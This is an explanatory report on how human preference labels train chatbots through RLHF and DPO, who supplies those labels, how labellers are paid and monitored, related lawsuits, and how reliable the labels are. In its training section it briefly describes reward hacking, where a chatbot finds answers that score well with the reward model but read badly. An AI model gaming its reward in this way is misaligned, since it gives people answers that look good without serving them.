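# Human preference data suppliers, model values and the annotation budgets of open developers

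## How do preference labels shape a model, and who supplies them?

Many AI developers train their chatbots partly on the judgements of paid people. A labeller (also called an annotator, rater or crowdworker) reads two answers that a model has written to the same prompt and records which one is better. This record is called a preference label. The best-known method for training on these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. Developers often buy the labels from suppliers, which are firms that recruit and manage labellers. The largest suppliers are now valued at 20 billion dollars or more.

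Since a label is a judgement about what is good, whoever makes or sells the labels may end up deciding what a model treats as a good answer. How much they can influence this depends on what happens to a label after a labeller makes it.

### From text predictor to chatbot

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue text fluently but answers questions badly. Nathan Lambert (2025) illustrates this in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, continued with muddled text about Jeb Bush, John McCain and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by training the same model further, replied in two sentences that it was George W. Bush and gave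 his dates in office.

Further training starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects good answers to a set of prompts and trains the model to reproduce them token by token. The model learns the format of a conversation, but it gets no examples of answers to avoid.

To collect preference labels, the developer gives the fine-tuned model a prompt, samples two answers, and asks a labeller to pick one. The method relies on judging being easier than writing. Many people who could not write a decent poem can say which of two poems they like better. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies the textbook, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two commercial chatbots. One is in neat rhyming couplets and the other is looser, and no fact settles which is better. The label is also only relative, so when both answers are wrong, the labeller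 still picks the less wrong one.

A developer cannot put a labeller in front of every answer a model writes during training, so it trains a second model to stand in for the labellers. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

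Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.5 and answer B a score of 1.5. The gap is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a labeller will choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

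Training runs this calculation in reverse. The developer starts with the labels and adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each label pushes on the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the other choice. When the gap is 1, a label for A pushes it up with a force of 0.27, and a label for B pushes it down with a force of 0.73. If 73 out of 100 labellers choose A, the pushes balance and the gap stays at 1.

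If A scores 1 point higher than B, every labeller might lean slightly towards A but waver, or about a quarter of them might firmly prefer B. The reward model can't distinguish these cases. Lambert points out more broadly that one score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the labeller's psychology and culture and the layout of the screen. Scores can't represent some patterns of preference at all, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

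The last stage is the reinforcement learning proper. The chatbot writes answers to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Labellers never see most of these answers. The reward model is only an imitation of their judgement, and a chatbot that chases its score too hard will find answers that score well and read badly, so developers usually subtract a penalty:

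average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved since the stage began, and β sets how much each step away costs.

### The shortcut: direct preference optimisation

This process takes two models, a delicate training loop and a lot of computing power. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Lambert writes in the chapter on such methods in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO solves the same problem with "literally the same data".

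The trick is algebraic. For any reward, the penalised objective above has an exact solution: the best chatbot is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then rescaled. Turn that around and the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula only the gap counts, so the shared term cancels:

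P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] )

π(A) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The chatbot's own probabilities now do the work of the scores. The developer fits them to the labels directly, which raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

DPO mattered most to groups without much money. Many of them were struggling to reproduce RLHF at the time, and most openly published chat models had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. According to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, it took until about autumn 2023 for people to find data and settings that worked, after which many others imitated two open models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2. DPO needs less training machinery than RLHF, but a person or a model still has to label which answer is better.

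### What makes a label useful

Developers can ask for that judgement as a rating, which scores a single answer (say, 4 out of 5), or as a ranking, which compares answers. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes rankings as the common choice for training, with ratings kept as extra information. One advantage of rankings is that they depend less on each labeller's personal scale. A strict labeller and a generous one may disagree about whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 but still agree that it is better than another.

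Labellers often mark how much better one answer is than the other. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while Anthropic's early work used eight points, which left no room for a tie. Before training, developers reduce these responses to a plain choice of one answer over the other, so a strong preference counts as much as a slight one. Developers can also turn ratings of individual answers into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

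It also matters which model wrote the two answers. On-policy data means labels on answers written by the model in training or a close relative. (Reinforcement learning researchers use the term more strictly, for data from the latest version of the model.) Models differ in their habits and mistakes, so if the labelled answers come from another model that apologises too much, training on the labels will teach the chatbot to avoid a fault it may not have and leave its own faults uncorrected. Lambert cites research in which on-policy data worked better than popular collections of answers from various models, though he adds that the need for it "is not well documented". His other evidence is indirect. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages, which makes sense if labels lose value as the model changes.

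A developer that wants the best human labels needs people available to read its model's answers during the weeks it is training that model, so it cannot simply download a set of labels or buy one and keep it for years. Suppliers mainly sell access to these people.

### From developer to labeller

A developer buying preference data must first get access to a supplier. Lambert, who bought such data while at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compares this to getting scarce computer chips, because suppliers favour large budgets and famous names, and a newcomer may have to wait. The developer and the supplier then agree on guidelines, which are written instructions for labellers on what counts as a better answer. Guidelines can run to many pages of priorities and corner cases, and outsiders rarely see them. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT,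 but later deleted them.

Labels arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract. The developer uses the first batches to find out where the guidelines are unclear, and expects to throw away a good part of them. By the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model, but at Hugging Face the training setup was not ready, and the team had to keep collecting labels on answers from models it had little confidence in.

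Several features of the supply chain keep labellers and model developers from knowing about each other. Suppliers often recruit under other names. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects from around the release of Llama 3.1, lists Outlier and Remotasks as subsidiaries of Scale AI and DataAnnotation as a subsidiary of Surge AI, while Labelbox runs a similar service, Alignerr, more openly. Labellers may not know whose model they are working on. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), follows a writer with the pseudonym Katya who took a job through the supplier Mercor. In a chat channel she shared with several hundred others, managers referred to the buyer only as "the client". The project paused two days after she started, and then it ended.

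Default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish the preference data they buy. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developer collected it. Nobody outside a company can therefore check whether the labellers followed their guidelines or whether the finished model follows them.

### The suppliers in late 2026

Scale AI and Surge AI grew alongside chatbots, using contractors who wrote example answers for early assistants and scored the assistants' attempts. In June 2025, Meta paid 14.3 billion dollars for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. The shares carry no votes, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese financial newswire item from December, but Wang still chairs Scale's board. Three months after the deal, the interim chief executive was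 already describing a move away from labelling towards applications, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). Scale AI (2026) now names two core businesses, data for frontier models and applications built on those models. Of the customers named in the December item, which are Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, the US Department of Defense and Meta, only Meta builds frontier models.

Surge has stayed closer to the original product. It concentrates on high-quality RLHF data and expert preferences, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese digest of reporting by The Information. Forbes values Surge at roughly $24 billion, compared with about $29 billion for Scale at the time of the Meta deal, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

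Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting site and turned to training data when AI developers kept asking it for professionals. It raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of 20 billion dollars. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, co-founder Brendan Foody (2026) describes the product as evaluations, data for training after pretraining, and simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Foody also claims a network of more than five million experts. That number reflects sign-ups more than work, since Mercor's own figure for people active in a given week, as reported by 凤凰网, is about 30,000. Foody wants to sell to ordinary companies too, but about 91% of revenue in the first half of 2026 still came from developers of foundation models, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

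Handshake and Micro1 have similar businesses. Handshake matches lawyers, doctors and programmers with AI projects. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*, citing The Information, put that business's gross sales at nearly $1 billion a year by April 2026, up from about $550 million in January. According to Inc. Russia, Micro1 sells experts' assessments of model answers as well as ready-made datasets, some of which it can sell to several customers at gross margins of 80 to 90%. Snorkel AI, which first sold software, now sells finished datasets and training environments rather than hours of human labour.

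Smaller and more open developers have often bought labels from other suppliers. Lambert used Prolific, a platform better known for finding participants for academic studies, when he was at Ai2, and Toloka when he was at Hugging Face. China has newer suppliers, including UniPat, which was reportedly in talks in September 2026 to raise about $300 million from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. Some developers collect part of their preference data without a supplier. Google has brought some of its labellers in-house, and chatbot companies also collect preferences for free by showing users two answers and recording which one they pick.

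### How much of the work is still preference labelling?

How much of the suppliers' work is preference labeling is unknown. Scale, Mercor and Snorkel don't break down their revenue by type of work in their public announcements, and a contractor can do several types in the same week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes people on these platforms writing prompts, evaluating a model's reasoning and grading its output, and groups all of this under "tasks".

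The trend in spending on preference labels is clearer than their share of the total. Around the release of Llama 3.1, preference labels were gaining ground because models had become good enough to write most of their own example answers. Thomas Scialom, who led post-training work on Llama at Meta, said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences. Since then, the growth has moved to other products. According to a plausible explanation from 凤凰网, chatbots trained on people's scores became good at sounding clever without becoming reliable, while models improved at programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether code runs. Developers wanted similar checks for law, finance and advertising copy, and began paying professionals to write them.

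One such product is the rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a task must meet. On Katya's first project, people wrote a prompt, then an ideal answer, then an exhaustive list of what made it ideal, and each task took hours. Another product is the training environment, a mock-up of real software in which an AI agent attempts a job and an automatic check tests whether it succeeded. Mercor bought Deeptune, which had spent two years copying hundreds of business applications for this purpose. A November article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), describes the same shift in China, from tagging data to building tasks, environments and verifiers. Alex Ratner, Snorkel's chief executive, described a similar shift in a Reuters interview, which CNA published as *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*.

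Ratner and Foody both sell the newer products, so their claims warrant some scepticism. Surge's reputation still rests on preference data. Katya's next project, judging chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, was similar to the old work. Arena, which grew out of a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, reached about 100 million dollars in annualised revenue within eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses. Its customers may use them to test models rather than train them, though. Lambert says that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the preference data used in the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI models.

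Rubrics move human judgement to an earlier point in the process. A labeller comparing two answers decides one case, and many labellers' quirks may partly cancel out in the reward model. A rubric writer decides in advance what will count, and the developer can apply that decision to every answer the model writes for the task. The question of whose values enter through preference labels therefore applies to rubrics too, where fewer people may have more say.

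The values expressed in preference labels may come from the developer that writes or approves the guidelines, the supplier that picks the labellers, or the labellers' own tastes. Budget is a separate problem. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to use may be unable to afford six weeks of new human labels, and may use labels from a stronger AI model instead. A developer can have either problem without the other, since it can buy a million careful labels that express the wrong priorities, or write excellent guidelines and have nobody to apply them.

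## Who does the labelling, and on what terms?

Two broad groups of people make preference labels. Crowdworkers, many of them in Kenya, the Philippines, India and Pakistan, do short tasks for low pay. Professionals and recent graduates judge answers in their own field and earn much more by the hour. Some platforms, such as Scale AI's Outlier, recruit both general freelancers and subject experts.

### What the work pays

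Data labellers are generally between 18 and 30, mostly live in low-wage countries and earn little for their level of education, according to research by the sociologist Antonio Casilli that AFP reported in 2025. Hourly figures are hard to find. SOMO, a Dutch centre that researches multinational companies, cites a 2025 Equal Times investigation in which Scale workers in the Philippines reported earning less than the minimum wage, with no health insurance or paid leave. Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, has said that it offered four times the local minimum, according to Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Neither account covers pay for preference labelling, because the Philippine workers were labelling data for self-driving cars and Sama was defending its pay for content moderation.

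Rates for professionals are easier to find and vary widely. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (November 2025) reported that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors earned hundreds of dollars an hour. The highest figure is in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (February 2026).

Ordinary rates are much lower. Katya, the writer in 凤凰网's October 2026 feature, came to Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting work from $45 an hour. A later project paid her $8 an hour less than an almost identical earlier one. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), a lawsuit alleges that Outlier promised recruits $25 to $40 an hour and then cut or refused their pay. In October 2026, Clubic's *IA : des travailleurs de l'ombre portent plainte pour violation des règles*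 put the rate for European freelancers on Outlier, whose tasks include ranking answers, at $20 an hour.

Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), which The Star reprinted from The New York Times in August. That averages about $133 per contractor per day, equivalent to about three hours of work at $45 an hour or eight hours at less than $17 an hour. At that average, few contractors can be earning hundreds of dollars an hour all day.

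Suppliers can find plenty of applicants because many graduates can't find other work. Job postings on Handshake, which runs a job site and also sells training data, fell by more than 16% in the year to August 2025, while applications per job rose by 26%, 凤凰网 reports. Some people even pay to get the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Outlier. A developer that pays for a labeller in Europe may therefore get someone else's judgement.

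### Conditions on the platforms

The most detailed account of the professionals' work is an investigation by the journalist Josh Dzieza, which 凤凰网 carried in Chinese and Longreads excerpted in English. More than 30 workers spoke to Dzieza, most of them under pseudonyms. Bianet published similar accounts from other contractors. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on interviews with more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors, nearly all of whom helped to train language models.

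Applicants' first interview is usually with software. Katya's interviewer at Mercor, a male voice named Melvin, asked specific questions about her CV. She found the conversation strange but fairly pleasant. Bianet reports that such interviewers assess what people know and how they talk, including their filler words and pace. Mercor says it accepts 1 to 2% of applicants. If the software favours a certain way of speaking, it narrows the range of people who make the labels.

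Once hired, Mercor's contractors install a program called Insightful, which times their work to the second and monitors what they do on their computers. Mercor may deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. If contractors don't type for a few minutes, they get a message asking whether they have been working. The data companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and to stop contractors from using AI to do the work.

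Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that, over time, projects demanded more work for less money and with tighter limits. A retail specialist who wrote requests meant to make a model fail initially had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. Chris, a television writer, started turning Insightful off while he read instructions so that he would look faster. When he ran over the limit, he stopped the clock and finished the task for free. He had seen colleagues disappear the day after they mentioned in the chat channel that a task had taken too long.

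Victoria, a communications specialist who spoke to Bianet, worked on a project where the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and contractors received no pay for tasks that ran over. The workforce tripled at about the same time. She had been billing 20 hours a week but billed only three hours in total over her last two weeks, and nobody paid her for the time she spent refreshing the screen for tasks. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, had a steadier job with helpful team leaders for two years. Then he and about 30 colleagues learned by email that the project was over.

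Contracts reinforce the secrecy about clients. One Mercor agreement lets contractors say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. They may not name the client, even to a colleague, and people who discuss projects on public forums replace the projects' code names with invented ones. However, four contractors on Outlier and Alignerr knew they were reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbots, as Smith reported in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (2025).

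These accounts come from people who agreed to speak to a journalist or researcher, and people with complaints are probably more likely to do so, so we can't use the accounts to estimate what share of labellers has a bad experience. Some of them also liked the work. Katya enjoyed her first project and said it felt like having a real job. Victoria was thrilled at first to watch her earnings rise on the screen. Bianet says some contractors thrive on flexible, well-paid work in a poor job market. The work was Chris's only income.

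Scale says that the feedback it receives from contributors is "overwhelmingly positive", according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. That feedback is also weak evidence, because Scale controls contributors' access to their next task. Still, the complaints about time limits and unpaid overruns come from workers at several suppliers who don't appear to know each other, so it is hard to attribute them all to one badly run project.

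### Lawsuits in the United States and Kenya

Most of the American cases are about whether labellers are employees, with a right to the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, or independent contractors. *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a post by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers, explains California's test. The law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. The second will be especially hard to prove for a company that sells labels.

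Steve McKinney, who worked for Outlier, sued Scale in December 2024. The complaint alleged that the company took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks ran longer than its estimates, and moved people to worse-paid projects without notice. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million, and the San Francisco court has preliminarily approved the settlement. It covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. Because the parties settled, the court never ruled on whether labellers are employees.

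Another suit against Scale, from January 2025, alleges that contractors suffered psychological harm from violent and sexual material they had to read and answer. The company told Inc. (*Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*) that work on harmful content is critical to making AI safe, and that it doesn't take projects that may include child sexual abuse material. Another worker, Chloe Agape, sued in May 2025 over unpaid meetings and calls. The same day, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale's pay practices that it had begun by August 2024.

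In the case against Surge AI, also from May 2025, Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II alleges that the company made labellers do unpaid training and set near-impossible time limits that cut into their pay. Surge didn't respond to the Los Angeles Times' request for comment for *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025). Bianet still listed the claims as open in 2026.

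In June 2026, a startup asked a federal judge in Texas to send a misclassification suit to arbitration, which is usually private, so the dispute may never get a public trial (Morse, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*, 2026). The startup seems to be Mercor, since the report describes a hiring startup that supplies workers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A month later, a proposed class action in California accused another recruiter of AI trainers of misclassifying thousands of college students and others (Morse, *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, 2026).

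Mercor also faces at least seven class actions over a data breach that allegedly exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots. Plaintiffs say the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor told The Wall Street Journal that it strongly disputes these "speculative claims" and complies with the law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

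The Kenyan cases involve content moderators, who remove abusive posts from Facebook. They matter for labelling because they test whether a technology company is responsible for conditions at a contractor. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator at Sama, sued in 2022, and more than 180 others followed in 2023. They complain of low pay, long hours and little help coping with what they had to watch, and seek $1.6 billion. Meta argued that it did not employ them and had no activities in Kenya. In September 2024, Kenya's Court of Appeal let the cases against Meta go ahead, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reported.

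Progress since then has been slow. In the latest ruling, the judge only ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, though allAfrica's April 2026 headline, *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama*, makes the ruling sound bigger. The case was back before the Nairobi labour court on 19 October 2026, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). By then, another 30 former moderators had filed their own claim, as Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

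Sama had stopped moderating content for Meta but kept other services, such as labelling data for AI. In April 2026, Meta ended a major contract with Sama's Nairobi office, and Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs. Meta says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard in their markets, but that does little for workers when the contract ends.

### What European law covers

On 27 October 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands. The group says Outlier unlawfully monitors more than 900,000 freelancers and makes them upload identity documents and repeated videos of their faces, according to AFP's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. The complaints describe up to 19 trackers, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group in Paris, found that the resulting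 file was detailed enough to rebuild a whole work session as a video, as Marchandon reports in *Une association de défense de la vie privée porte plainte*.

Scale called the claims unfounded. In *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, it told Reuters that contributors know their pay before they accept a task. It also said the tool that records screen activity runs only on certain projects, and only after contributors opt in and switch it on. But contributors who need the work may not feel free to refuse the recording.

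The complaints rest on data protection law. The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) deals with employment itself, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers companies that organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly online, with automated monitoring or decision-making. It applies to work done in the EU, wherever the company is headquartered. Outlier seems to fit this description, as does Mercor when it hires in Europe.

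If the facts show that a platform controls and directs the work, the directive presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. National law decides what counts as control, so labellers in France and Austria could be classified differently. Other rules also protect the self-employed. For example, a human must make any decision to close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons if it refuses to pay. Under these rules, Chris's colleagues who vanished would have had a right to an explanation if they had been working in Europe. Labellers in Nairobi or Manila get no such protection, even when Europeans use the model.

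### Could these conditions change the labels?

The interviews and court complaints are evidence of how people work, but they don't compare labels made under tight and loose time limits. That comparison would require giving the same pairs of answers to randomly assigned groups. Bianet cites Utrecht University studies that found unpredictable work causes distress and burnout among low-paid crowdworkers, but those studies measured the workers' health. The effect on labels is mostly an inference from incentives.

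Pay terms can give labellers a strong incentive to rush. According to Clubic, an Outlier freelancer has 20 minutes for a task at $20 an hour, and the pay halves if the task takes longer. If the lower rate applies to the whole task, 19 minutes of work earns $6.33 and 25 minutes earns $4.17, so a labeller who spends six more minutes checking a claim in an answer loses about $2. Outlier has also offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to interviews by Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab. Someone who worked for 16 of those hours would have less than five minutes per task.

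A hurried labeller can still see which answer is longer, better organised or more confident, but finding a false statement in a fluent answer takes more time. Time pressure should therefore do little harm when one answer is plainly bad, and much more when labellers have to check facts to tell which answer is better.

How much hurried labelling harms a reward model depends on whether labellers make the same mistakes. Suppose careful labellers would choose answer A over answer B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 2 between the answers' reward scores. If 30% of labels become coin flips, A is still chosen about 77% of the time and the gap shrinks to about 1.2, so the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. If those 30% instead all go to B because it looks more polished, A is chosen only 62% of the time and the gap falls to about 0.5. Once labellers use that shortcut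 for more than about 43% of labels, the reward model will score B higher. More data helps average out random errors, but it can't correct a shortcut that all the labellers share.

The evidence that pressure leads people to use AI is firmer. The retail specialist with the shrinking time limit eventually turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her requests harder for a model. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and rewrite it if it did. This is one person's admission, and her job was to write prompts, so it doesn't show how common the practice is among people who compare answers. If a labeller did the same, the developer would be paying human rates for a chatbot's opinion.

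Turnover could also reduce quality, because new labellers need time to learn what the guidelines mean. A supplier that triples its workforce halfway through a project, or replaces people who miss a new time limit, has to start much of that learning again.

Fear of removal probably has a different effect from haste. Contractors on Victoria's project worried that a single badly rated task could end their job. SOMO cites reports from September 2025 that, elsewhere in the industry, GlobalLogic fired people who were improving Google's Gemini models after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. A labeller who fears losing work has good reason to choose the answer that a reviewer will find easiest to defend, which will often be the cautious or conventional one.

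Developers want some of this conformity, since they write guidelines to keep personal taste out of the labels. But Victoria's team leaders rarely answered questions about changes to the guidelines, so labellers had to guess what a reviewer would accept. If labellers elsewhere do the same, insecure work shifts influence over a model's values from them to the people who rate their tasks and decide who stays.

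## How far can preference labels be trusted?

A developer can check a batch of labels by sending the same pairs of answers to two labellers and measuring how often they make the same choice, which is called inter-annotator agreement. Two labellers choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63% agreement is only 13 percentage points better than chance.

Two agreement rates from 2022 still serve as reference points. OpenAI reported about 73% agreement among the labellers for InstructGPT. Anthropic reported about 63% in its early work on a helpful and harmless assistant, but this was agreement between crowdworkers and its own researchers. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, reports that its human labellers agreed on nearly 80% of 300 randomly chosen samples, above the 60 to 75% it uses for comparison.

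### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each labeller finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At 73% agreement, p is about 0.84, so about one label in six is wrong. At 63%, p is about 0.755 and nearly a quarter of labels are wrong. (The equation also has a solution below one half, for labellers who do worse than chance.) *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which studies how to monitor and pay labellers, cites 2023 research that found noise above 20% in many datasets.

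A developer can reduce these errors by collecting three labels for each pair and taking the majority. The majority is right if all three labellers are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Source of the agreement figure | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one labeller | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 63% | 0.755 | 0.85 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 73% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
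| *TaP* | nearly 80% | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Three mediocre labellers together are about as accurate as one good one, but they cost three times as much. Five labellers with an accuracy of 0.755 each would together reach about 0.90. The same money could instead buy single labels on three or five times as many pairs, and a reward model already averages labels across similar pairs to some extent.

Label errors also limit how well a developer can test a reward model. If labellers are right 75.5% of the time, a perfect reward model will match only 75.5% of their labels, and a model that matches more has learned some of the labellers' mistakes.

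In the Anthropic row, the researchers were probably more accurate than the crowdworkers. If the researchers were right 85% of the time, 63% agreement implies that the crowdworkers were right only about 69% of the time.

All of this assumes that each pair has one right answer, and often it doesn't. If 84% of people sincerely prefer answer A and 16% sincerely prefer B, two labellers will agree 73% of the time without anyone making a mistake. Agreement will also be 73% if everyone agrees on the easy 46% of pairs and tosses a coin on the hard ones, but then a majority vote adds nothing, because the majority of three coin tosses is as random as a single toss. Real data probably contain some of this mixture. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts and disagreed most about those in the middle and upper-middle of the range.

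Independence is doubtful too. If every labeller falls for the same polished but wrong answer, they agree perfectly and the label is still wrong.

### Agreement in newer datasets

The largest recent open sets of human preference data come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project, which reports agreement as Cohen's kappa. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

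When two choices are equally common, annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and 63% to 0.26. For scales with several points, HelpSteer uses a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. On a scale from 0 to 4, a one-point gap counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-point gap.

In *HelpSteer2* (2024), about 1,000 labellers rated individual answers, and agreement between their first helpfulness ratings was only 0.465, measured by kappa. After the supplier put each rating through at least two human reviews and some automated checks, kappa rose to 0.706. Some of that gain must come from catching careless work. But overruling an unusual judgement raises kappa just as much as correcting an error, so the final figure partly measures how well the supplier enforced a common standard.

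*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 on 40,476 comparisons, and more than 0.8 in each of its four parts. It used specialists for science, programming and languages other than English. If one labeller marks A as slightly better and another marks B as slightly better, weighted kappa treats their labels as close, even though they chose opposite winners. The 0.890 therefore doesn't mean that labellers chose the same winner 89% of the time, and a developer can't put it into the formula for p.

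### Do labels record preferences at all?

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that labellers have a preference, even if they sometimes report it wrongly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that labellers often have none. They start from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness.

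The paper distinguishes four types of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion on the question, and the paper recommends that developers discard it or give it little weight. A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it can change with the wording. It contains some information, and the remedy is to ask a better question. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, for instance when a labeller misreads the scale. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across wordings, and the paper recommends keeping it for training.

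Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling the types apart by repeating a question later, rewording it, reversing the order of the answers, and comparing responses to related items. But if one labeller consistently read "helpful" as "informative" and another consistently read it as "comforting", both would pass all of these checks, and their disagreement would look like a difference in taste.

Two of the checks used existing data from PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, the harm ratings from Li and colleagues. Both use scales of about 100 points. The paper counts a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points.

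The overall inconsistency rates are hard to interpret. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent, but an appendix gives 55% of about 44,000 pairs at what should be the same threshold. In about half of the 136 cases, the chatbot's answers were not identical, so the labeller may have had good reason to score them differently. In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 observations (36%) were inconsistent. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful. About 106 of the 240 inconsistencies are cases where people rated the prompts as expected, according to the classification in the paper's appendix.

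The stricter tests are more convincing. In 44 PRISM cases, the same person scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. In one of the constructed preferences, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers acknowledge that these classes depend on their own judgement of whether anyone could have a real preference about the content, and that a sample made up entirely of inconsistent cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

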